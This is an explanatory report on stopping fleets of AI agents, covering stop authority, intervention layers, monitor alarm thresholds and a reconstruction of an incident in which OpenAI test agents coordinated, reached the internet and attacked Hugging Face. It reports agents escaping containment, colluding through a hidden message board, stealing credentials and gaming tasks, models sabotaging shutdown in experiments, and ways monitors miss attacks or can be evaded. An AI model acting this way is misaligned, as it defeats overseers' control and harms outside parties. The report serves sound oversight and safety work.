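# Shutting down AI agents at scale: who decides, what triggers the decision and how the order travels

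## What has to be decided when many AI agents are stopped at once

A mass shutdown of AI agents is a single decision that halts many of them together. An AI agent is an AI model run by a program that lets it take actions with tools, accounts and code. For example, an agent can look up an address, send an email and file the reply, whereas a chatbot drafts the email and leaves the rest to its user. A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs on the same model or platform. Within a fleet, one agent or program (the orchestrator) may start and direct other agents (its sub-agents), so the number of agents can grow without a person launching each one.

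When many AI agents are stopped at once, somebody has to decide who may order the stop, on what grounds, which firm carries it out and when the agents may run again. Public debate usually calls the subject a "kill switch", a term from factory floors, where one button cuts the power to one machine, but a fleet of agents runs on many machines, which often belong to several firms. These decisions matter more as agents take on work that other people depend on. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agentic systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where a sudden halt could itself cause damage.

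### The model, the program and the system

An agent's model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Engineers call running the model inference, and without it an agent cannot choose its next action. A program around the model, often called the harness, passes instructions to the model, reads its output and carries out the actions the output requests. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law provides for halting dangerous technologies, uses the example of an email. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program, which has access to the mail account, sends the email. Perez calls the whole assembly the "system". In practice, it includes the orchestrator, the connectors to outside tools and the services those connectors reach.

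Because of this division, an agent can be stopped without the model's cooperation. An instruction to stop is only more text for the model to process, and whether the agent stops then depends on the model's output. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The situations were contrived, so the results show that this behaviour is possible but not that it is common. The program that executes the model's requests, however, is conventional software. An administrator can revoke its credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let an agent use an account or service), close the account or cut the connection. The model may keep producing requests after that, but nothing will execute them.

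The administrator must be able to reach the program. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and the script. A harness that loses its connection to one company's model can switch to another's, just as an understudy can replace an actor. The harness may also be only 20 to 30 lines of code, spread over several computers anywhere on the internet, and Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems right for a program nobody can locate, but it is much too gloomy for a company that is stopping its own agents and has kept track of where they run. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in the same article that a stop at the scale of a building or a data centre "could be trivially easy".

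### What a mass shutdown is not

Operators routinely end single sessions without anyone else noticing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. Only the account-wide setting comes close to a mass shutdown, and it covers only one customer. A larger shutdown might stop all agents that use a particular model, no matter who runs them.

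Pausing training is a different measure, because it interrupts the making of a new model and leaves finished ones in use. Proposals for such pauses, among them *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), rely on limits on the computing power that goes into training, on capability levels that trigger a halt to development and on controls at data centres. Some of the hardware would serve both purposes. A pause in training does nothing, however, about an agent that is already logged in to a customer's accounts. (The distinction blurs where a developer trains or tests a model by letting it act with real tools, since agents are then at work inside the development process.)

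A company can also withdraw a product, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order. Agents built on a withdrawn model stop as a side effect, though some may keep running if their programs can switch to another model. Retiring an old model is less disruptive because the provider usually gives notice and customers move their work elsewhere beforehand. A mass shutdown interrupts agents in the middle of their tasks, and the people who depend on them may get no warning.

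### Seven steps from alarm to restart

Getting from the first sign of trouble back to normal service takes seven steps: detect, assess, decide, transmit, carry out, verify and restart. For a small fleet, one engineer may do all seven in a minute, but for a large one different people handle different steps, often at different firms, and each handover takes time.

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and assessment means working out what it is and where it comes from. The two can be days apart. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion by agents without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI, by Perez's account, traced it to its own agents four days later. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the origin of the incident first among the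 things an official would need to know before ordering a shutdown. The second is the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that would halt the incident.

Whoever holds stop authority, the recognised right to order a stop, decides whether to take that measure or wait. People who have the right and the means to order a stop may still not use them. Perez points to aviation, where rules require pilots to break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but pilots do so in only about 3 percent of cases.

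The order then has to reach someone who can execute it, and the recipient has to be sure that it is genuine. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to know who owns the shutdown mechanism and how to contact them. A channel that accepts orders from anyone is itself dangerous. In one case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

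It is hard to judge from outside whether companies could carry out a large shutdown quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance is to replace. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the advice is that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. How much such advice helps depends on whether organisations practise following it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, says in Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026) that he knows of no public evidence of AI companies holding anything like a fire drill. They may hold drills in private.

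Verification means checking that the activity has stopped everywhere, including in places the operator's own screens do not cover. Then someone with restart authority, the right to decide that the agents may run again, has to judge whether the cause of the shutdown is gone. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to company frameworks, and found that none fully specifies when operation may resume.

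### Where a stop can take hold

CSET's account sorts shutdown mechanisms by intervention level, the layer at which somebody can interrupt the agents. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the parties with technical control of the stop. The owner isn't necessarily the company that developed the AI or the party with authority to order the stop. For example, an official might have the right to order a disconnection that only a cloud company's engineers can perform.

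Every level allows narrow and broad measures. Feldgoise and colleagues note that on a network, an owner can block a single IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) or cut the connections between many. In the physical infrastructure, a measure can cover anything from one chip to an entire data centre. The table lists narrow and broad measures for six levels, with the party that usually controls each.

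| Intervention level | Usual owner | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Company running the agents | End one session | Halt the whole fleet |
| Model provider | Company serving the model | Cancel one customer's key | Stop inference for all customers |
| Cloud | Company renting out the servers | Suspend one server | Suspend a customer's account |
| Network | Network operator | Block one IP address | Cut connections between many addresses |
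| Chip | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect all the chips on a site |
| Electricity | Data-centre operator or power company | Cut power to one rack | Cut power to the site |

A large technology company may own several levels at once, running its own agents on its own model in its own data centres, while smaller firms rent almost everything.

Broader measures interrupt more unrelated work, so the right level depends on the incident. For a customer who misuses a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking an address, restricting access to the model, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips. An agent that has left a contained environment without its operator's knowledge may call for several broad measures at once, coordinated across firms. Measures lower in the table do not guarantee a cleaner result. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why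 is it hard to build* (2026) points out that AI workloads run across many data centres, with backup systems that preserve the work when a machine fails. These backups can also hinder a deliberate shutdown.

### Perez's four questions and the escalator button

A list of switches does not settle who may use them. Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device, and breaks it down into four questions:

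- What can be stopped, at which point, how fast and with what harm to others? (Perez calls these the technical affordances.)
- Who may stop it, and against whose objection? (Interruption authority.)
- What evidence is enough to justify the stop? (Epistemic triggers.)
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it? (Epistemic standing.)

All four questions are easy to answer for the red button beside an escalator. It stops one machine, immediately and usually safely. Anyone present may press it when they see a person in trouble, which takes no training to recognise.

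Even so, the arrangement fails in two opposite ways. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they show how much can depend on whether bystanders press a working button.

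The opposite failure is stopping an escalator needlessly, which can throw riders off their feet. Under London's transport byelaws, doing so is punishable by a fine. Washington's transit authority once preferred not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

### A rented model on a rented cloud

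Suppose a wholesaler runs three hundred agents that check invoices, maintain suppliers' records and send payment instructions to a bank. It rents the model from an AI company and the servers from a cloud company. One Saturday night, some of the agents start replacing suppliers' bank details with wrong ones.

No single control shuts down all of the wholesaler's programs. Its IT staff can halt the programs they know about. The AI company can cancel the wholesaler's key, which cuts off access to that model, but programs with a second provider as backup will carry on. The cloud company can suspend the servers, but a copy of the program on another machine will keep running. None of these measures stops the bank from acting on instructions it has already received. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes of a similar case that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent,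 and does not correct records it has already changed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, raises the same doubt about kill switches and rollbacks in general where agents take irreversible actions. Gulf News also reports the NCSC's advice that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, because ending the agents' own processes may not be enough.

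A company also has to decide who may stop its agents. At the wholesaler, a night-shift clerk who spots a wrong account number has no administrator's rights. The head of IT has them, but halting three hundred agents would also delay Monday's legitimate payments, so the finance director will want a say. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that when a company buys business software with AI inside it, the vendor and the customer's chief information officer each have a claim to control the shutdown. In the same article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to prepare by dividing their agents into small groups and giving each workload an identity whose access they can revoke. The wholesaler could then stop the agents that edit records and let the others finish.

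The AI company and the cloud company could act without waiting for the wholesaler, but they have reasons to hesitate. Either would be cutting off a paying customer on a suspicion, and Perez notes that a party that profits from continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt it. Stopping the model itself would also halt every other customer's agents, including those doing nothing wrong.

Above all, there is no visible danger. A wrong bank detail looks much like a right one, and Perez describes how an agent can drift beyond its task through steps that each seem reasonable, none of which would warrant a stop. The information that would reveal the pattern is split among several parties. The AI company can see requests and outputs but does not know which account number is correct, and the cloud company sees servers under a normal load. A supplier knows its own account number but learns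 of the change only when the money fails to arrive, and it has no authority over the wholesaler's agents. So the clerk, who by midnight has found four wrong records among several thousand routine changes, has to judge whether to report a fault on Monday or wake the head of IT.

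## How unusual behaviour becomes a trigger for shutdown

A trigger is the signal or finding that permits or requires a stop. The wholesaler's clerk found the four wrong records by eye. No staff could read every action in a fleet of thousands of agents, so operators use a monitor, a program that scores the agents' actions and raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold. Someone has to set that threshold, which is difficult because serious misbehaviour is rare and a large fleet creates millions of chances for error.

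### What monitors watch

The simplest signals are counts. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends in IT Brew that companies route their agents' requests through a gateway, a server that every request has to pass through, where they can look for spikes in the rate of calls, unusually large data transfers and repeated refusals of permission. These checks would catch an agent that normally edits ten suppliers' records a night and has just edited four hundred, but they would probably not catch the clerk's four wrong records.

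Many models write out their reasoning before they act (the "chain of thought"), and a second model can read it. A database query looks the same whether the agent is checking an invoice or hunting for a password, but the reasoning may show which it is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's monitors now examine reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity together for signs of deception, sabotage or the removal of data. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised contact between agents. Such contact needs separate attention because each message can look harmless to a monitor that checks one agent at a time.

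An agent's text can also mislead a monitor. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes models that refused a malicious request in words and later began to carry it out, so a monitor that closed the case at the refusal would have missed the action. The monitor's own account may also be unreliable. Fortune (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July incident at Hugging Face, found that AI-written analysis of the agents' reasoning was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Reconstructing an incident is harder than flagging a suspicious line, but the person who receives an alarm at night may have little more than an AI-written summary to go on.

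### From a score to an alarm

To turn a monitor's scores into an alarm, the operator has to choose a rule for combining them (such as treating each action separately or taking the highest score in a whole task) and a threshold above which the alarm sounds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a monitor with good scores can still make a bad alarm. Gao tested monitors that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. In one test, an agent's tools returned text containing hidden malicious instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them.

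Researchers often grade a monitor by how often it scores a harmful attempt higher than a harmless one. Gao's monitor ranked about 92 percent of such pairs correctly. But when Gao set a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5 percent of cases, no harmful attempt scored high enough to reach it, so the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had followed the instructions. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64 and 72 percent at the same setting. A threshold can also produce a different false alarm rate on new data than on the data used to set it. Two that Gao set for 10 percent false alarms produced 19 and 20 percent in the test.

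The risk of a false alarm during a task depends on the number of steps the monitor checks as well as on its alarm threshold. If a monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless task of ten steps has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. At twenty steps the chance is 64 percent. An operator who halts an agent at every alarm therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate per task, which can be many times the rate per step.

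One remedy is to use a loose threshold for review and a strict one for halting. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested both on a monitor for catching agents as they leak information. The loose threshold caught most leaks but flagged 5 percent of harmless control calls, a tolerable rate if each flag only sends one call to a reviewer. The strict threshold flagged 0.1 percent of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but it caught only 21 percent of the leaking calls.

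### Why most alarms are false

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is high for a large fleet. Suppose 30,000 agents work around the clock, about the number that were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Suppose also that a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of agent-hours, that three agents a day really misbehave and that the monitor catches 90 percent of them. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the sum works:

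- The fleet works 30,000 × 24 = 720,000 agent-hours a day.
- The monitor raises 720,000 × 0.001 = 720 false alarms a day.
- It raises 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 real alarms a day.
- The share of alarms that are real is 2.7 ÷ 722.7, or 0.37 percent.

When harmful behaviour is rare enough, a monitor that correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless agent-hours is still wrong in more than 99 percent of its alarms. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Harmless hours so outnumber harmful ones that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms.

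Catching all three cases would raise the share of real alarms to only 0.41 percent. Cutting false alarms would help far more, but for half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one agent-hour in 267,000. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a 5 percent false-alarm rate with 95 percent confidence. Certifying a rate of one in 267,000 would take about 800,000 agent-hours by the same formula. The fleet would produce those in 27 hours, but someone would have to establish that they were all harmless and independent of one another.

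Laboratory results can look much better simply because misbehaviour is more common in the test. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for monitors of coding agents, uses a test set in which 639 of 7,935 runs, about 8 percent, go wrong. If a monitor caught 90 percent of those runs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, 61 percent of its alarms would be real, even though its false-alarm rate would be far worse than the one in the example above.

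Large operators handle the volume of alarms by filtering them in stages. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents before execution, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is roughly 700 a day, though Mint's figures do not show how many were harmful. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, or one to two in every thousand according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. About 50 cases a week reach a human.

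In the worked example, a second check that kept 90 percent of the real alarms and only 1 percent of the false ones would leave about seven false alarms and 2.4 real ones a day. About a quarter of the remaining alarms would then be real, and two people could investigate them all. This works only if the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes, which is hard to achieve with two models trained on similar data. Without such a filter, the reviewers become a weak point. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes that a reviewer's attention declines as more actions are escalated, but it simulates this effect and did not test it on people.

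### What monitors have caught in tests

The 90 percent catch rate in the example is generous compared with one leading developer's published results. Axios reports that Anthropic, in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, caught 12 in some trials but not others, and missed 20 every time. The published figure of 50 percent therefore seems to count an attack as caught if the monitor flagged it at least once. The average for a single trial must have been lower, at most 47 percent. Repeating the check would not have helped with the 20 attacks that were always missed. Attacks built to test a monitor are presumably harder to spot than ordinary misbehaviour, so the everyday catch rate may be better.

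OpenAI reports a more favourable result. It states in its technical report that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, another of its monitors, which reviews risky actions before agents take them, would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI already knew how the incident had unfolded when it ran these tests. To judge the monitoring settings, one would also need to know how often they would have paged the security team in an ordinary week.

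A monitor can also flag the right agent at the wrong time. Felicia and colleagues tested a monitor with 847 fixed rules that flagged 86 percent of the runs that went wrong, but more than three quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still doing legitimate work. Only 23 percent came within three steps after the agent went wrong, about what random timing would achieve. Taken alone, the 86 percent figure makes the monitor look far more useful than it is.

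### Counting alarms across a fleet

Since a single alarm is weak evidence, a company might stop the whole fleet only when many agents trigger alarms within the same hour. In the example, the monitor produces an average of 30,000 × 0.001 = 30 false alarms an hour. If they are independent, the hourly number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 30, so the probability of n false alarms in an hour is e⁻³⁰ × 30ⁿ ÷ n!. In most hours the number falls between about 25 and 35. The table shows how often chance alone would stop the fleet.

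| Alarms needed within one hour | Chance of a false stop in any hour | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52% | 2 hours |
| 40 | 4.6% | 22 hours |
| 50 | 0.05% | 80 days |
| 60 | 0.0001% | about 120 years |

The 120-year figure for a threshold of 60 assumes that agents behave independently, but agents in one fleet don't, because they run on the same model and often in the same program. If a faulty update makes 1 percent of them keep repeating a harmless call, the monitor raises 300 extra alarms in an hour, enough to cross every threshold in the table. An update to the monitor could also cause false shutdowns. If it doubled the false-alarm rate to an average of 60 an hour, even the threshold of 60 would stop the fleet about every other hour.

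A burst of alarms shows that something has changed for many agents at once, which may be an attack or a bad release. Before halting everything, the person on duty can check whether the burst began soon after the latest update and whether the flagged agents have contacted one another.

The same threshold misses small groups. Suppose twelve agents start working together on something harmful and the monitor flags all twelve within an hour. The expected number of alarms rises from 30 to 42, but the chance of reaching the threshold of 60 is only about 0.15 percent, so the twelve would almost certainly be left running.

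Counting alarms within smaller groups helps. If the operator divides the fleet into a hundred groups of 300 agents that share a task, each group averages 0.3 false alarms an hour. A rule that pauses a group at six alarms in an hour would fire by chance about once every eighteen months across the fleet, and it would catch the twelve agents if they belonged to the same group. It would miss them if they were spread across twelve groups, which is another reason to watch contact between agents. A faulty update could still trigger pauses in many groups at once.

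### Slow drift

Some agents go wrong gradually, without any step that stands out. A method from factory quality control, the cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

Here x(t) measures how unusual step t is, with 0 as normal. The allowance k is the deviation the operator accepts at each step, and h is the alarm limit. The sum S starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long spell of normal behaviour does not offset unusual steps later.

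If every step an agent takes is slightly unusual, with x = 1, and the allowance k is 0.5 and the limit h is 3, the sum grows by 0.5 a step. It equals the limit at step 6 and exceeds it at step 7, when the alarm fires. A monitor that checked each step separately, with a limit of 2, would never fire. A single large deviation still triggers a quick response, since one step with x = 4 takes the sum from zero to 3.5. The method fails for an agent that stays just under the allowance. With x = 0.4 the sum stays at zero, and lowering k to catch such an agent causes more false alarms from harmless ones.

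The cumulative sum relies on each step being at least a little unusual, but an agent can also do damage through a sequence of ordinary steps. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records, saves them in a working file and emails a summary that contains the raw data. The paper's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only go up, because an agent can't undo having read a password. Twelve rules turn the combination into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

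Dhodapkar and Pishori studied how agents move between these levels by running 40 simulated tasks about nine times each with the model Claude Sonnet, which gave 357 records. They used 285 of them to estimate how likely an agent at one level is to be at each other level one step later. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, which can be used to calculate the chance of a violation within the next five steps. At the mild level, that chance was 85 percent in research and communication tasks but under 5 percent in system administration and code debugging. The monitor looks up the chance for the current kind of task and intervenes when it exceeds a threshold.

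On the remaining 72 records, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7 percent) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 harmless runs (11.8 percent). Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 38 percent of harmless runs. When it also saw the three latest actions, those figures rose to 58 and 47 percent, so the added context mainly made it flag runs more often.

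These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the type of task almost completely predicts whether a run ends in a violation. All 100 research and communication runs ended in one, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 runs in the two technical categories did. A rule that flagged every run in the first two categories and none in the others would have caught 97 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the runs without one. That is about as good as the monitor, but Dhodapkar and Pishori did not include such a rule in their comparison. Some violations may also have been harmless. As they acknowledge, the monitor detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed the sensitive parts.

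The study makes a good case for setting thresholds by the kind of task, but a false-alarm rate of 12 percent is far too high for automatic halts. A company whose agents complete 10,000 harmless tasks a day would get about 1,200 false alarms. The rate may be acceptable if an alarm only means that a person has to approve the next email. The value of an early warning also depends on the response. Felicia and colleagues give no credit for an alarm that comes before an agent has gone astray, since halting it then would interrupt legitimate work. Asking for approval instead would cause little disruption.

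### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose a stop costs C whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. Let p be the probability that it is. Carrying on then costs p × L on average, while stopping costs C. Stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C ÷ L.

If halting the fleet costs 5 million dollars and would prevent a loss of 500 million, the operator should stop the fleet once the chance that the alarm is real reaches 1 percent, even though the alarm is then 99 percent likely to be false. The rule assumes that the stop prevents the whole loss. If a late stop prevented only half the loss, the threshold would rise to 2 percent. The figures for p and L will usually be rough guesses, and a tenfold error in L moves the threshold by a factor of ten.

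An operator that bears only part of the loss has a higher bar for stopping its agents. Suppose it would pay 50 million of the 500 million dollars, and customers and strangers would bear the rest. A stop costs 5 million, so the operator's bar is 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent. At a probability of 5 percent, letting the agents run costs everyone together an average of 25 million, five times the cost of a stop. The operator's share of that is only 2.5 million, so it saves money by letting them run. Between 1 and 10 percent, a company that follows its own interest will keep running a fleet it ought to stop, even if it judges the danger correctly.

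Under the same rule, one alarm may justify pausing one agent but not the fleet. In the worked example, an alarm has a 0.37 percent chance of being real. Pausing a single agent for an hour might cost 100 dollars and prevent a loss of 100,000 dollars, so the operator should pause it if that chance is above 0.1 percent, as it is here. The threshold for pausing the fleet is 1 percent, which the alarm does not meet. The relevant probability is also lower for the fleet, because a real alarm may concern a fault in only one agent. If one real alarm in ten reflects a problem that the whole fleet shares, the chance of such a problem after a single alarm is about 0.04 percent.

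Better evidence can change the answer. After the second check described earlier, a quarter of the surviving alarms are real. If one in ten of those points to a shared problem, the chance is 2.5 percent, and at these costs the operator should halt the fleet. (Waiting for the second check is sensible if it takes minutes and the damage builds up over days, and a mistake if the damage comes first.)

However, more information does not always improve the decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined AI overseers that check other agents' work, with and without a detailed trace of how it was done. With the trace, the share of flawed work they missed fell from 1.4 percent to zero, but the share of sound work they wrongly flagged rose from 39 to 60 percent. Per 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The trace is therefore worth having only if a missed error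 does at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true of a mistaken million-dollar payment, but hardly of a typo in an internal memo.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

US stock exchanges set their triggers in advance, so nobody has to make such calculations on the day. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal session. A 7 percent fall halted trading on four days in March 2020.

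The thresholds of these circuit breakers are public and fixed in advance, so no one needs the courage to stop the market or has a chance to lobby the exchange for a delay. Brokers know what will happen at 7 percent and can prepare for it. For agents, a fixed rule would also take the decision away from a company whose private threshold is too high, provided that somebody else had set the rule's threshold.

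The comparison with stock market halts is imperfect. A stock index is a single public number, and a halt is meant to slow the same fall that triggers it. A count of alarms is only indirect evidence of harm, and the operator can change the count by adjusting its own monitor. A market halt also ends after a set time, whereas stopped agents may need repair before they can run again.

Publishing the thresholds also carries a risk. Traders who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it, and someone misusing a fleet of agents could stay just below a known limit. A company could avoid this by keeping the exact thresholds confidential and letting an outside auditor check that it had not quietly raised them. It could still publish which kinds of alarm lead to which kinds of stop and how long its staff may take to clear an alarm, as OpenAI has done with its 30-minute limit for the most severe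 alarms.

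## From alarm to decision inside an AI company

Between 27 June and 19 July 2026, OpenAI's security systems raised three alarms about the company's agents. Staff let the agents run after the first alarm. After the second, they took a compromised server offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later. They began to stop the tests only after the third alarm, and by then about 700 agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

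OpenAI's technical report on these weeks appeared on 26 August, as did *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, but their remit did not cover the company's investigation and response, so the only account of what OpenAI's staff saw and decided comes from OpenAI.

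### Three alarms and a restart

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Staff had a warning in late May, a month before the first alarm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The people who led the July response either had not heard of the board or did not understand what it meant.

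On 27 June a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a hacking test, and found that the agents were leaving each other messages on a shared server for software packages. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the staff may have expected the agents to probe their surroundings, since an attempt to break out looks much like the assigned work.

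The server failed late on 4 July under the agents' traffic. An alarm the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and to signs that someone had gained administrator privileges. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

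The restart was probably the most consequential of these decisions. Responders had repaired the flaw they knew about and treated the case as a break-in at one server. The same research model then went back to the same test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 tasks did most of the searching for ways to cheat.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new runs. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI started further batches on 10 and 11 July, when the board was already busy. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was clearly unethical and declined to take part. OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning, but it had not connected them to these tests, so nobody received an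 alert.

Many of the agents stopped around the start of 12 July, including all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators do not know why they stopped, and OpenAI's list of key events contains no order to stop them. Other agents continued the attack.

Hugging Face, the target, ended the OpenAI agent's attack. Its security software uses a language model to separate real signals from noise, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. Its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 on 13 July. The attack had run over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that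 a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it. It could shut the agents out but could not stop them, and for six more days they worked on OpenAI's internal systems instead. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

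OpenAI's third alarm came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, which connected the two investigations.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The decision of 27 June is easier to excuse, because the message board was then one oddity in a test designed to provoke hacking. By 5 July responders had evidence that someone had taken over a server, so there was a much stronger case for keeping the tests stopped until they understood how it had happened.

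### Five parts of the delay

Each step on the way to a stop adds to T, the time between the first harmful action and the moment the last agent halts:

T = t(detection) + t(assessment) + t(decision) + t(transmission) + t(completion)

The third alarm is a useful example because OpenAI has published times for it. The times below are measured from 08:46 on 13 July, when agents regained administrator powers over the package server.

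| Part | From | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 13 July, 08:46 | Alarm, 19 July, 12:03 | 6 days 3 hours |
| Assessment, decision and transmission | 19 July, 12:03 | First runs stopped, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Completion | 19 July, 17:37 | Last known version of the model shut down, 29 July | About 10 days |

Detection took up nearly all of the time before the first stop. Even if staff had decided to stop the agents the moment the alarm sounded, the agents would have had more than six days. But the five and a half hours after the alarm also mattered, because in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a cluster of research machines.

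OpenAI took longer to stop the models behind the attack than to block new launches of ExploitGym, which it had done by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models. But on 25 July the company stopped training and inference on the main model and others derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down another, little-used version that staff had identified in the meantime. To stop a model everywhere, a company needs a list of the model's saved copies and the models derived from it, and the dates suggest that OpenAI was still compiling one during the shutdown.

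### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure the company adopted after the attack. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system flags a concern.

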